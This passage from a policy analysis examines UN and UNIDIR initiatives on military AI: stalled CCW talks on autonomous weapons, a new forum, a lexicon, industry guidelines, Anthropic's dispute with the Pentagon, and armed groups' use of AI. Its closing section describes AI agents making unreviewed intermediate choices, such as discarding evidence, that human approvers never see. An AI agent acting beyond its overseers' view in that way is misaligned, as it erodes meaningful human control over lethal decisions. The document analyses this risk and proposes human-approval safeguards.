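On 20 October, nine days before the First Committee voted, Geiss told journalists that Guterres's appeals for a treaty were increasingly resonating. The best evidence for this comes from the CCW, where 42 states declared in September 2025 that they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' text. A year later more than 70 supported using it that way, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). Automated Decision Research works for Stop Killer Robots, but at least the figure of 42 is easy to check against the states' public joint statement.

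Halfway through the review conference, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states as supporters in its announcement, *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Jurist describes them as either supporting a binding instrument or being open to negotiating one, which is a weaker claim and probably a safer one. Even so, 86 votes would have been enough if the CCW could decide by a two-thirds majority of its parties.

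The votes in New York show much less growth in support. The 2026 resolution had one fewer supporter than the 2023 one. It called for more, so keeping support almost level was an achievement, but the United States opposed the resolution.

Geiss was right that more governments were willing to negotiate. Under a consensus rule, however, a single objector can block an agreement no matter how many governments support it, and between 2023 and 2026 the United States, which has the world's most powerful military, joined the objectors. Geiss did mention "serious obstacles" to regulation at the same briefing.

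### Negotiating outside the CCW

Before the conference, Grete Herlofson, the head of the Norwegian Red Cross, urged Norway and other countries to prepare a "parallel process" for a treaty outside the CCW. Løvold concluded afterwards that governments serious about legal rules would now have to pursue them elsewhere. The Security Council is an unpromising alternative because Russia and the United States both have a veto, although it can impose duties on every UN member and held its own debate on 24 November.

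States have twice before gone outside the CCW to negotiate a weapons ban. In 1996 its parties tightened their rules on landmines but did not ban anti-personnel mines. Canada then invited every willing government to sign a ban by the end of the following year, and 122 did. In 2006 the CCW's parties failed to agree on negotiations about cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs over a wide area. Norway started separate talks a few months later, and 107 states adopted a ban in May 2008. Each treaty took less than a year and a half from the first invitation to a finished text.

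The usual objection is that the major military powers would not join a ban on autonomous weapons. The United States, Russia, China, India and Israel have joined neither of the earlier treaties. Without them, a ban might bind mainly countries that have no such weapons, and leave the drones used over Ukraine unaffected.

The treaties banning anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions have worked better than this objection implies, at least in peacetime. Recorded annual casualties from mines and similar explosives fell from about 9,000 in 1999 to fewer than 4,000 in 2013, although the end of several wars and extensive mine clearance also contributed. Textron, the last American maker of cluster bombs, stopped producing them in 2016, even though the United States had never joined the ban. But Russia has laid enormous numbers of mines in Ukraine, and the United States sent Ukraine cluster munitions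 in 2023 and anti-personnel mines in 2024. The stigma against these weapons was weakest in a major war, which is where armies are now developing autonomous drones.

Autonomous weapons would also be harder to ban this way than mines. Inspectors can watch a government blow up its stock of mines, but a government cannot easily prove that a drone will never select its own target, since a software update could quickly add that ability. In the 1990s many generals thought they could manage without anti-personnel mines, but few today would say the same about drones that keep working when the enemy jams their radio links.

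A protocol negotiated in the CCW would not bind the major powers either unless they chose to join it. Russia could spend two years weakening the text and then stay out. Supporters of the CCW route have to argue that Russia and the United States would join a weak protocol, or at least be embarrassed to ignore one they had helped to write. That is possible, but neither country has shown much sign of doing so.

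The two routes can be combined, as they were for the Arms Trade Treaty. In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked the treaty at a UN conference that worked by consensus. Its supporters took the finished text to the General Assembly, which adopted it within a week by 154 votes to 3. Governments that want rules on autonomous weapons could do the same with whatever draft the experts have in 2028, or earlier if the 2027 sessions make no progress. The arms trade case was easier because the United States voted for the treaty and the text was complete before anyone blocked it. Russia has strong reason to object to an autonomous weapons text long before it is finished.

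## The initiatives UNIDIR presented

At the October briefing, Geiss presented a discussion forum, a lexicon of AI terms, guidelines for companies and a project on armed groups. UNIDIR also included most of these subjects in its programme of events for delegates to the First Committee, which met from 5 October to 6 November. The projects don't oblige anyone to do anything, so they don't need the government support that binding rules do. A protocol on autonomous weapons needs Russia's consent, and a treaty outside the CCW needs governments willing to go ahead without the major military powers.

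### The Centre of Excellence

The projects belong to UNIDIR's Centre of Excellence on AI, Peace and Security, which opened in Geneva on 17 June 2026. In UNIDIR's launch interview, *A new home for AI governance* (2026), Geiss said many people were already working on rules for AI, but specialists in arms control, human rights and development were doing so in separate discussions that didn't connect well. Giacomo Persi Paoli, then head of the institute's security and technology programme, said many of the most advanced practices in testing and risk management come from outside the security field. He wanted the Centre to bring them in.

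UNIDIR divides the Centre's work into three pillars: knowledge (research), dialogue (meetings) and action (training and practical guides). The institute did all of this before 2026, and it describes the Centre as an umbrella. Its website now lists an annual AI conference, a 2024 roundtable, the company guidelines and a database of national policies under the Centre's name. The training may be the most useful part, because a small defence ministry that wants to buy targeting software may have nobody on its staff who knows to ask for the false-alarm rate.

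UNIDIR runs the Centre itself. UNIDIR says an advisory council provides expert advice and the forum is for consultation, so a government or company that joins the forum can apparently give its views but not vote. The Centre's page lists eight staff besides Geiss, including a fellow and a research assistant.

Switzerland is the most visible backer. UNIDIR (2026) announced that the Swiss state secretary, Alexandre Fasel, would speak at the launch reception with some of the "founding partners", whom the invitation didn't name. Swiss and Pakistani diplomats were on the agenda of a briefing that morning (UNIDIR, 2026). Pakistan is a useful partner because it has nuclear weapons, buys many of its arms from China and was the first country to call for a ban on autonomous weapons, in 2013. A Centre with only European hosts would look less neutral. Geiss's statement that all five major nuclear powers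 had contributed money also helps the Centre look neutral.

The Centre promises to keep discussions going between summits. UNIDIR (2026) has advised the hosts of REAIM, a series of conferences on responsible military AI, and took part in the third one in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. Reuters reported that only 35 of the 85 countries there endorsed the final declaration, and that the United States and China were not among them. A permanent office in Geneva can keep officials from those countries talking, but a lack of contact is probably not the main reason many of them didn't sign.

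### The forum

UNIDIR planned to open the forum with Switzerland and Pakistan on 22 October. Independent reports of the opening and a list of members are hard to find. On 11 November the Centre's page was still inviting governments, companies, international organisations, academics and civil society to join, and said participation was open to anyone committed to the subject. The invitation does not show who attended the opening.

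The forum's value will depend largely on who joins. If American and Chinese officers met there with engineers who build targeting software, they could discuss questions that rarely come up in the CCW, such as how long an officer needs to look at a file. The forum will add little if its members are mainly diplomats and researchers who already meet at UNIDIR's other events. Armies and their suppliers might also join but send only their public-relations staff.

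Geiss called the forum the first and only one of its kind within the UN system, according to Global Issues. At least three other UN gatherings had already addressed some of the same topics.

| Gathering | Who takes part | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| States' informal exchanges on military AI, June 2026 | States, with international and regional organisations and the ICRC | Three days |
| RAISE, UNIDIR's roundtable, since March 2024 | 26 named members from companies, universities, ministries and other bodies, and some unnamed ones | Continuing |
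| UNIDIR's Global Conference, since March 2025 | Diplomats, soldiers, companies, researchers and civil society | Two days in 2026 |
| The new forum | Open to all of these groups | Permanent |

The June exchanges don't contradict Geiss, since their mandate, quoted by UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, describes them as exchanges "for States". UNIDIR's own conference, which followed on 18 and 19 June, is a closer match. UNIDIR's *Global Conference on AI, Security and Ethics 2026* (2026) describes the participants as "the multi-stakeholder community", but the conference lasted only two days.

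The roundtable is the initiative hardest to reconcile with Geiss's claim. UNIDIR's *RAISE* lists two Microsoft employees, academics from China and Russia, and officials from the defence ministries of Kenya and Singapore among the participants. It describes the group as a platform for engagement across regions and sectors, which is nearly what the forum is supposed to be. The claim holds only if "such" means both permanent and open to anyone. Openness could benefit a country or company that was not invited to the roundtable, although a group of 26 people who know each other may speak more frankly than a large open forum.

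### The lexicon

The lexicon was due on Friday 23 October, but Radio Santa Fe calls UNIDIR's launch that day a lexicon "project", which suggests the work was only starting. UNIDIR already has a similar lexicon for space security.

A military AI lexicon might help because states define terms such as "autonomy" differently. The Pentagon's directive defines a weapon as autonomous if it can select and engage its own targets once activated. In a 2018 position paper for the Geneva talks, China described autonomy as the absence of human intervention and control during the entire process of carrying out a task. A drone that picks its own targets while an officer watches and can call it back is autonomous by the American definition but arguably not by the Chinese one, because the officer keeps some control throughout.

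After a near miss in the South China Sea, the two governments might promise not to send autonomous weapons within 50 kilometres of each other's ships. If China then sent ten of these drones, it would believe it had kept the promise because an officer could recall each one. An American captain who learned that the drones choose their own targets would see a broken promise, or perhaps the start of an attack. American negotiators may also have given up something, such as patrols in a certain area, for a limit that China never thought it had accepted.

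If a lexicon listed the two meanings side by side, the negotiators could notice the difference before they signed. They might then replace the word with "a weapon that selects its own target, whether or not a person can recall it".

Translation causes similar trouble. UN News lists "safety" and "security" among the terms UNIDIR wants to clarify. Spanish, Russian and Chinese generally use one word for both, and the Spanish text about the briefing uses only *seguridad*. Governments could therefore differ on whether a promise to test a model for "safety" means checking for accidental failures or for vulnerability to hackers.

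However, diplomats sometimes want vague wording, as they did for the CCW's 2023 mandate. A lexicon that exposed every difference in how states understand a term would make some agreements harder to reach. This would hurt preliminary talks, where vague wording keeps all states taking part, but exposing the differences would probably improve a promise about what drones may do near warships.

UNIDIR also has to decide whether to recommend one meaning for each term. Doing so would mean taking sides in disputes like those over "identify" and "lethal", while only listing the meanings in use would not require any government to change anything. For the lexicon, UNIDIR could copy the definition in the CCW experts' September text, which followed what the Swissinfo journalist Dorian Burkhalter called "heated discussions". It would still have to explain what "autonomy" means for a drone that only navigates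 by itself, or for software that breaks into a computer network.

### Guidelines for companies

UNIDIR and the UN human rights office launched the Framework of Responsible Industry Behaviour for AI in the Military Domain at the A Coruña summit in February, but it appears to have been unfinished. On its project page, UNIDIR calls the framework "proposed" and describes what it will contain, and in October the UN's news writers still said UNIDIR was preparing it.

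The argument for such guidelines is that engineers determine much of what an officer can do long before the officer uses the system. At the summit, Geiss said that with proper governance military AI could help reduce harm to civilians, partly by "highlighting uncertainty". Software does this only if someone designs it to. If a developer reduces all the evidence on a target to one score that shows no uncertainty, the officer is much less able to check it.

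UNIDIR says the framework will address companies' choices in design, data, testing and support after delivery. The published description has no detailed requirements for each stage, so the last column of the table gives examples of what a useful guideline could require.

| Stage | What the company decides | What a guideline could ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Whether the officer sees the evidence or only a score | Access to the original footage, and a reject button as easy to use as the approve button |
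| Data | Which images and records train the software | A record of where the data came from and which places or groups of people it leaves out |
| Testing | Which errors to measure, and under what conditions | Rates of false alarms as well as detections, from trials with tired officers on full shifts |
| Support | How to update software that is already in use | New tests after each update, and warnings to every customer when one of them finds a fault |

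The examples differ in how hard they would be to carry out. A company can add the reject button in a day. Trials with officers on full shifts take months and need the army's help. The company may be unable to warn other customers about a fault if the army that found it classifies it to keep enemies from learning what causes errors in its software.

UNIDIR wants to base the framework on international law and the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011. Under those principles, companies should find out what harm their business might do, prevent it where they can, and help put right the harm they cause. The principles fit a clothing company with a dangerous factory fairly well, but they are harder to apply to a supplier of targeting software, whose product is meant to help kill people and whose customer keeps its use secret. If a strike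 hits a school, the supplier may be unable to learn whether its software proposed the target.

A government could make the guidelines binding on its suppliers by writing them into its contracts. UNIDIR encourages this because it wants governments to use the framework as a guide to responsible purchasing. A defence ministry could, for example, refuse to pay for software without a published false-alarm rate, or require the supplier to keep logs that investigators can open after a strike. The guidelines would remain voluntary for the rest of the industry. Few governments outside the largest military powers buy enough to impose such terms alone, so several of them would have to demand the same terms.

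UNIDIR hopes to involve large defence companies, start-ups, software developers, subcontractors and investors. It publicly lists Microsoft, Hitachi America and the Japan Defense Technology Foundation as contributors, and says others chose not to be listed. Palantir, which builds Maven, isn't on that list. Contributing doesn't commit a company to endorse or follow the result.

### Whether voluntary rules delay binding ones

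Campaigners for a treaty have reason to be wary of these initiatives. An American delegate arguing for voluntary norms on autonomous weapons could cite UNIDIR's framework as proof that companies and governments are already dealing with the problem.

The history of the Guiding Principles, on which UNIDIR is building, supports this worry. In 2014 the Human Rights Council set up a group to write a binding treaty on business and human rights. The United States and European members of the Council voted against it, partly because they thought it would undermine the voluntary principles. More than ten years later, the group still had not produced a treaty.

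But the same principles also led to binding laws. In 2017 France required its largest companies to publish and carry out plans to prevent serious human rights abuses in their operations and supply chains, and in 2024 the European Union adopted a similar directive, which it later weakened. Legislators could borrow ideas that companies had already accepted in principle. The voluntary rules seem to have helped national lawmakers, but also to have given opponents of a treaty an argument.

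UNIDIR's *From Cyberspace to AI* (2026), published a month before the briefing, looks for lessons for military AI in a less encouraging precedent, the norms of responsible state behaviour online. In 2015 a UN expert group agreed on eleven such norms, including one against damaging another country's critical infrastructure in peacetime. The General Assembly endorsed the group's report on 23 December. The same day, hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. Russia had supported the norms, but American prosecutors later charged officers of its military intelligence service over the attack. The norms gave other governments a standard by which to condemn the attack but did not prevent it.

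The objection about delaying a treaty is weaker against UNIDIR's framework than against voluntary norms for states. A government could easily want both the framework, which covers what companies build, and a CCW protocol, which would cover what armies do. The CCW's consensus rule has also delayed a treaty for years, independently of UNIDIR. Even if the talks go smoothly, a protocol is years away, and companies will sell a great deal of software before then. UNIDIR could further reduce the risk of delay by stating in the framework that it is no substitute for a treaty.

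### Microsoft's two roles

Microsoft provided about 2 per cent of UNIDIR's revenue in 2025. It also helped UNIDIR start the RAISE roundtable in March 2024 and now contributes to the guidelines. The other two named contributors also have people on the roundtable. One member is a manager at Hitachi America, and another is a researcher at the Japanese foundation who also works for Fujitsu's defence business.

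Microsoft has an interest in what the guidelines cover because it sells cloud computing to armies. In August 2025 the Guardian, with +972 and Local Call, reported that an Israeli military intelligence unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers. The company investigated and cut off some of the unit's services the following month. The Guardian reported that the unit had already moved the data and planned to use Amazon's cloud instead. If the guidelines covered computing services as well as the makers of AI models and weapons, Microsoft would have to check its military customers more closely.

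UNIDIR can reply that it needs companies to take part. Diplomats don't know what a test of targeting software costs or which logs engineers can keep, and rules written without that knowledge tend to be impossible to follow or trivial. The human rights office is a partner in the project and has no obvious reason to protect Microsoft. 2 per cent of revenue is too little to buy an institute's loyalty, although the money may matter more in a programme that UNIDIR has to fund from donations.

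The involvement of unnamed contributors is harder to defend than Microsoft's. Readers can check the final guidelines for gaps that suit Microsoft's business, but they can't do the same for companies UNIDIR doesn't name. The February roundtable with industry was also closed, under the Chatham House rule, which lets participants repeat what they heard but not identify who said it. Secrecy may have made the companies franker about their failures. UNIDIR could keep the discussions private and still publish successive drafts, a list of every contributing company and the main changes each one asked for.

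### What happened when Anthropic refused

A 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense tested how far a company's own rules can limit military use of its AI. Anthropic had a defence contract worth up to $200 million and sold the Pentagon its Claude models under terms that ruled out their use for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that AI contracts allow "any lawful use". Anthropic refused to drop its two limits. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote on 26 February that fully autonomous weapons might one day prove critical to national defence, but that current models weren't reliable enough to power them.

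The next day President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products and gave the Pentagon six months to phase them out. Hegseth declared the company a risk to the military supply chain, a label the government normally keeps for companies linked to foreign adversaries. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon.

Anthropic sued, and on 26 March a federal judge in San Francisco, Rita Lin, temporarily blocked the government's measures. She called them "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation", meaning punishment for speaking out. On 8 April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a separate designation the Pentagon had made under another law. The rulings left Anthropic shut out of Pentagon contracts but free to work for other agencies while the cases continued.

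Anthropic's rule controlled what the company agreed to sell. It had much less effect on what the Pentagon could do, because other companies were ready to take over. OpenAI said its contract also ruled out autonomous weapons, but the wording it published bars the model from independently directing such weapons only where law, regulation or the department's policy requires human control. That policy is the Pentagon's own directive, which doesn't forbid weapons that select people as targets and which the department can rewrite.

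UNIDIR's framework could in theory solve this problem. If every capable supplier accepted the same limit, the Pentagon couldn't get around it by changing suppliers. But each company would be tempted to leave the agreement when a large contract came up, and the guidelines have no penalty for leaving. Hegseth had also threatened to use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence. A voluntary guideline would give a company little protection against that.

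American forces began bombing Iran on 28 February, the day after Trump's order, and used Maven with Claude to find and rank targets. Anthropic's two limits didn't forbid this kind of decision support, since officers approved the strikes. The best-known refusal by an AI company therefore didn't cover the use of AI that most of Geiss's warning is about. To affect that use, company rules would have to address evidence, review time and error rates. The table of examples above suggests that UNIDIR's framework could address these if its contributors want it to.

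### Armed groups

The project with Austria and UNITAR, the UN's training institute, builds on research that UNIDIR began in 2025. In *Countering the proliferation of artificial intelligence* (2025), UNIDIR complained that officials tended to reduce the problem to terrorists getting hold of autonomous weapons. It planned to study first how armed groups could obtain, adapt or build AI, and then whether export controls and similar measures would stop them. UNIDIR's *Artificial intelligence proliferation* (2025) names large language models and commercial drones converted for military use as two case studies.

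Geiss said that such groups already use AI in their operations, but the best-documented public cases involve propaganda. In 2023 the monitoring organisation Tech Against Terrorism reported that it had archived more than 5,000 pieces of AI-generated content from terrorist and violent extremist circles. The Washington Post reported that Islamic State supporters began publishing video bulletins with AI-generated newsreaders after the group's gunmen killed more than 140 people at a concert hall near Moscow in March 2024. Using AI this way saves editing work and may win recruits, but it doesn't make attacks more sophisticated.

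AI has also been used for planning, but mostly by individuals. Las Vegas police said that the soldier who blew up a Tesla truck outside a hotel in January 2025 had asked ChatGPT about explosives. OpenAI replied that ChatGPT had given him information already available on the internet. Anthropic reported in August 2025 that one hacker had used Claude to break into and extort at least 17 organisations, including hospitals and emergency services. That case supports Geiss better, because the software did work that would normally take a team.

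It is much harder to find public evidence that an organised armed group has used AI to plan a battlefield operation or run its supplies. Geiss may have seen such evidence in the research he referred to but did not name. Such use would also be easy to miss, because a militia that asked a chatbot to work out fuel loads for a convoy would leave no trace that an opponent could recognise.

Armed groups quickly adapted the last generation of cheap technology. By 2017 the Islamic State was dropping grenades in Mosul from shop-bought drones that fighters steered by hand. A group could now add free image-recognition software and a small computer to such a drone, like those in the Russian drones at Zaporizhzhia. It would still have to train the software on suitable pictures and make the parts work together, which takes some skill, but far less than building a missile.

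Export controls are poorly suited to this threat because they work at borders. A company that wants to sell a listed item abroad asks its government for a licence, officials check the buyer, and customs officers can inspect the shipment. A copy of an AI model doesn't pass through customs. A model with 8 billion parameters, the numbers that determine how it behaves, takes up about 4 gigabytes if each parameter is stored in half a byte. It would fit on a cheap memory stick, and the developer may have put it online for anyone to download. The Wassenaar Arrangement, through which 42 countries coordinate export controls, generally exempts software that is already in the public domain.

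The United States tried to control models directly. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule requiring licences to export the most advanced models, but it exempted openly published models, the free ones an armed group is most likely to use. The Trump administration withdrew the rule that May.

UNIDIR points out that drones and language models spread differently because they require different amounts of computing power, data, skill and money, so the remedies differ too. A company that runs a model on its own servers can watch for suspicious requests and close an account, as Anthropic did with the hacker, but it can't do anything about a model that someone has already downloaded. Controlling physical goods may be more effective against bombs and drones, though not against propaganda or hacking, which don't require anything customs could seize. The European Union restricts the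 sale of certain chemicals used in homemade explosives, and a bomber needs those chemicals no matter how good a chatbot's advice is.

The partners say they want to prevent misuse without restricting peaceful uses, which will be difficult because nearly all uses of the software are peaceful. The same image-recognition program can count sheep in a field or guide a drone to a propane tank. The project could do the most good by identifying where companies can check their users, where police can monitor the supply of parts, and where neither will work and governments should prepare for attacks instead. UNITAR could then train police and customs officers, who have powers UNIDIR lacks.

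### Advice on national strategies and AI agents

The day before the briefing, UNIDIR published its *Guidelines for the Development of a National Strategy on AI* (2026), which covers the technical, legal and political questions governments face when they bring AI into their armed forces. It got far less attention than the forum, but it could change practice sooner, because a defence minister can act on it without other countries' consent. A national strategy could set how many trained officers an army must have for each hundred targets it reviews in a day, or how long it must keep its logs.

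The most likely readers are governments that don't yet have such a strategy. Kenya hosted regional consultations on military AI in 2024 and 2025, and its defence secretary met Geiss at the February summit. Such advice can prevent mistakes that would be expensive to correct once an army has bought its software. It will probably have little effect on the United States, Israel, Russia or China, which have been developing military AI for years. Most of the evidence behind Geiss's warning comes from these four countries.

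UNIDIR published *Agentic AI and International Security* (2026), on the risks of AI agents and possible safeguards, on 5 November, two weeks after the briefing. UNIDIR's *From intelligence to agency* (2025) explains that such systems pursue objectives and act to achieve them, instead of only analysing information. This difference matters a good deal for human control. An officer using ordinary decision support asks for a list of rocket launchers and gets one. If the officer instead told an agent to stop the rockets falling on a town, the agent might redirect a reconnaissance drone, discard two blurred images, choose among three batteries and return a finished plan.

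The officer who approves that plan also approves the choices the agent made along the way, and may not know about most of them. The CCW's draft rules would probably not apply, because a person still authorises the strike. A company could design the agent to stop for a person's approval before it discards evidence or moves a drone, though that would slow it down. UNIDIR's guidelines for industry could easily include requirements like that, and an army that wanted them could put them in its contract.
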